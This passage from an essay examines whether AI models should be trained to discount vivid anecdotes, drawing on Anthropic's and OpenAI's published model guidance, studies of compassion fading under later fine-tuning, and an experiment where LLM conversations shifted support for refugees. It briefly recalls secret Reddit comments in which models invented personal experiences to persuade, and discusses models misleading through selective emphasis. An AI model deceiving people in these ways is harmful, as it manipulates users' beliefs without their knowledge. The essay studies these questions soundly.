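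Horton's case is a good argument for correcting beliefs, and it doesn't require a verdict on identified lives. If the programme prevented more attacks than it allowed, people who opposed it to protect the public were mistaken by their own standards. (The evidence is open to doubt, because officials may have released the prisoners who were already least likely to offend.)

### What a "lives per dollar" instruction decides

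Telling a model to maximise lives saved per dollar closed the average gap in Raiyan's donation experiments, but besides correcting beliefs, the instruction imposes a moral view that gives no weight to a preference for helping the person in greatest danger. In the mining example, it would favour the ventilation by five lives to one. A user who agreed with Frick would get advice based on the assumption that Frick was wrong, even if the user had made no factual mistake.

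A charity that promises donors to save as many lives as possible can reasonably instruct its own assistant to resist vivid cases. A developer that trained a public assistant to do the same would be settling, for every user, a question on which England and Australia differ. Anthropic has made a related point about training Claude's character, saying that being heavy-handed in choosing values would make Claude less responsive to the variety of moral views people hold.

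A more neutral instruction would have the model estimate how many lives each option is likely to save and how large a risk each person faces. The model could then identify which option fits the goal of saving the most lives and which fits the goal of helping the person in greatest danger first. The third view is therefore the most defensible aim for training. Vivid cases should not sway the model's estimates, but users should remain free to decide whose claim is stronger.

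### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies' published rules are broadly compatible with that aim. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's uncertainty to be calibrated to evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with official scientific or government positions. A low official count of assaults would therefore not, by itself, be a reason to dismiss the prisoner's mother. Claude may appeal to emotions only "in ways that are accurate and relevant", and it must not create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. It should respect users' right to reach their own conclusions, but it should also avoid being deliberately vague to escape controversy, so that right doesn't excuse refusing to say whether a crime is rare.

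In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI announced a new version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

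*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage relevant to the third view. OpenAI objects there to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise information or consequences that the user has overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. By this standard, a model could tell a donor that the same gift might help more children elsewhere, but should not redirect the gift on the assumption that the donor would agree after some thought.

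OpenAI said that under an earlier version of its Model Spec, models should avoid steering users with an agenda. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Express uncertainty" among that version's headings. The first was a default that a user could explicitly override, while the second was a guideline, which is weaker because context alone can override it.

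Principles this general do not specify how much weight a model should give a single murder against a crime rate. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and are little help with difficult cases. Published rules also do not guarantee the behaviour they describe, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own.

### Possible effects on compassion

Training a model to resist vivid stories might also change how it treats the people in them. Askell and Carlsmith report that training Claude in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of itself. In their example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when users discuss emotional topics may conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the user. A model trained to answer every account of a death with a base rate might similarly become cold towards grieving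 people.

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, studied how later training affects compassion that a model has already learned. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, trained on 3,000 artificial documents encouraging compassion for animals. They then trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 programming examples. Another model graded the answers to 30 English questions about animals. The compassion score was 60.2% before this later training, 35.7% after the helpfulness examples and 65.2% after the programming examples. Chance could explain the small rise but not the fall.

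One question came from a farmer whose land was overrun by wild horses. The copy trained on helpfulness recommended culling and fencing, and estimated the cost per horse. The copy trained on programming also suggested culling, but mentioned the ethical difficulties and offered fertility control and relocation as alternatives.

Some of the fall may reflect a general loss of ability. The copy trained on helpfulness examples also fell from 56% to 22% on control questions, which test whether a model limits moral concern to things that could plausibly feel. Seawell and colleagues did not test a third kind of training, so they could not tell whether helpfulness examples are unusually damaging or programming examples are unusually harmless. Their evidence of a wider effect on moral reasoning is weak, because the programming copy's lead on a broader test was 25.5 points in one run and only 2.8 in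 another, apparently on the same 67 English questions.

An earlier study suggests that taught values can fade too. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared a model that learned compassion from documents with one that learned it from questions and answers. The first scored 76.8% and the second 40.4%. After further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%. A developer who trained a model to resist vividness would also have to check that the resistance lasted through later training.

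Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that documents about animals made a model more compassionate towards humans, whom the documents never mentioned. Indifference might spread in the same way. But a model can be compassionate and still pay attention to numbers. Part of their test measures whether models put harm to many animals above harm to a few, and the model trained on documents did better on that part than the one trained on questions and answers.

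None of these studies trained a model to resist anecdotes, so the risk that such training would make a model less compassionate is speculative. That risk is still a good reason to measure compassion before and after the training.

### Judging a story and persuading with one

A model can judge a story correctly and still use it to mislead someone. It could keep its estimate at 20% while writing a speech about a murdered woman that convinces a legislature the programme is dangerous. Askell and Carlsmith don't consider such a speech a lie if the user asked for it, because Claude and the user both know it doesn't express Claude's view. Whether Claude should write it depends on the harm it might do. A bereaved family may want help with a statement to a court, and a model that resists vivid stories in its own estimates should still be able to help them write it.

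The standard is stricter when a user wants information. If someone asks how common such murders are and the model replies with one harrowing case, the answer can mislead through selective emphasis even if every word is true. The secret Reddit comments described earlier were worse, because the models invented the experiences they used to persuade.

*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) tested how conversations with a model change people's support for refugees. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, which in Raiyan's basic experiment gave no more to a named child than it did when shown figures. In one kind of conversation, the model corrected misconceptions with facts. In another, it encouraged participants to consider refugees' fear and loss. In a third, participants imagined themselves in scenes such as leaving home or arriving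 at a border. A control group discussed cats and dogs.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more support rose than it did in the control group, among 554 people in the UK and 250 in Kenya.

| Conversation | UK: support for refugees | UK: support for policies | Kenya: support for refugees | Kenya: support for policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
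| Empathy | 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Role play | 9.7 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 6.0 |

The results do not show that emotional conversations in general persuade better than factual ones. In the UK, the two increases after factual correction could easily be chance, but so could the difference between factual correction and empathy. In Kenya, facts worked about as well as empathy. Role play had the clearest advantage, at least in the UK. It also lasted twelve rounds instead of six, although its effect on support for refugees remained after Bashardoust and colleagues adjusted for conversation length.

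None of the conversations detectably changed participants' general impressions of refugees, such as how warm or trustworthy they seemed. In a further UK experiment, no effect was statistically significant after two weeks, although the estimated effects of role play on both kinds of support were still positive.

Role play may have helped participants understand what refugees go through, which is relevant to how much help refugees should receive. Or it may have moved participants without teaching them anything. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that governments and charities could use such conversations to build support for refugees. Opponents could use the same method by having people imagine being attacked by a refugee. A model could run either conversation even if its own estimates resist vivid stories, so developers need separate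 rules for persuasion. Participants in this experiment at least knew they were talking to a model, which briefly explained the purpose of the conversation at the start.
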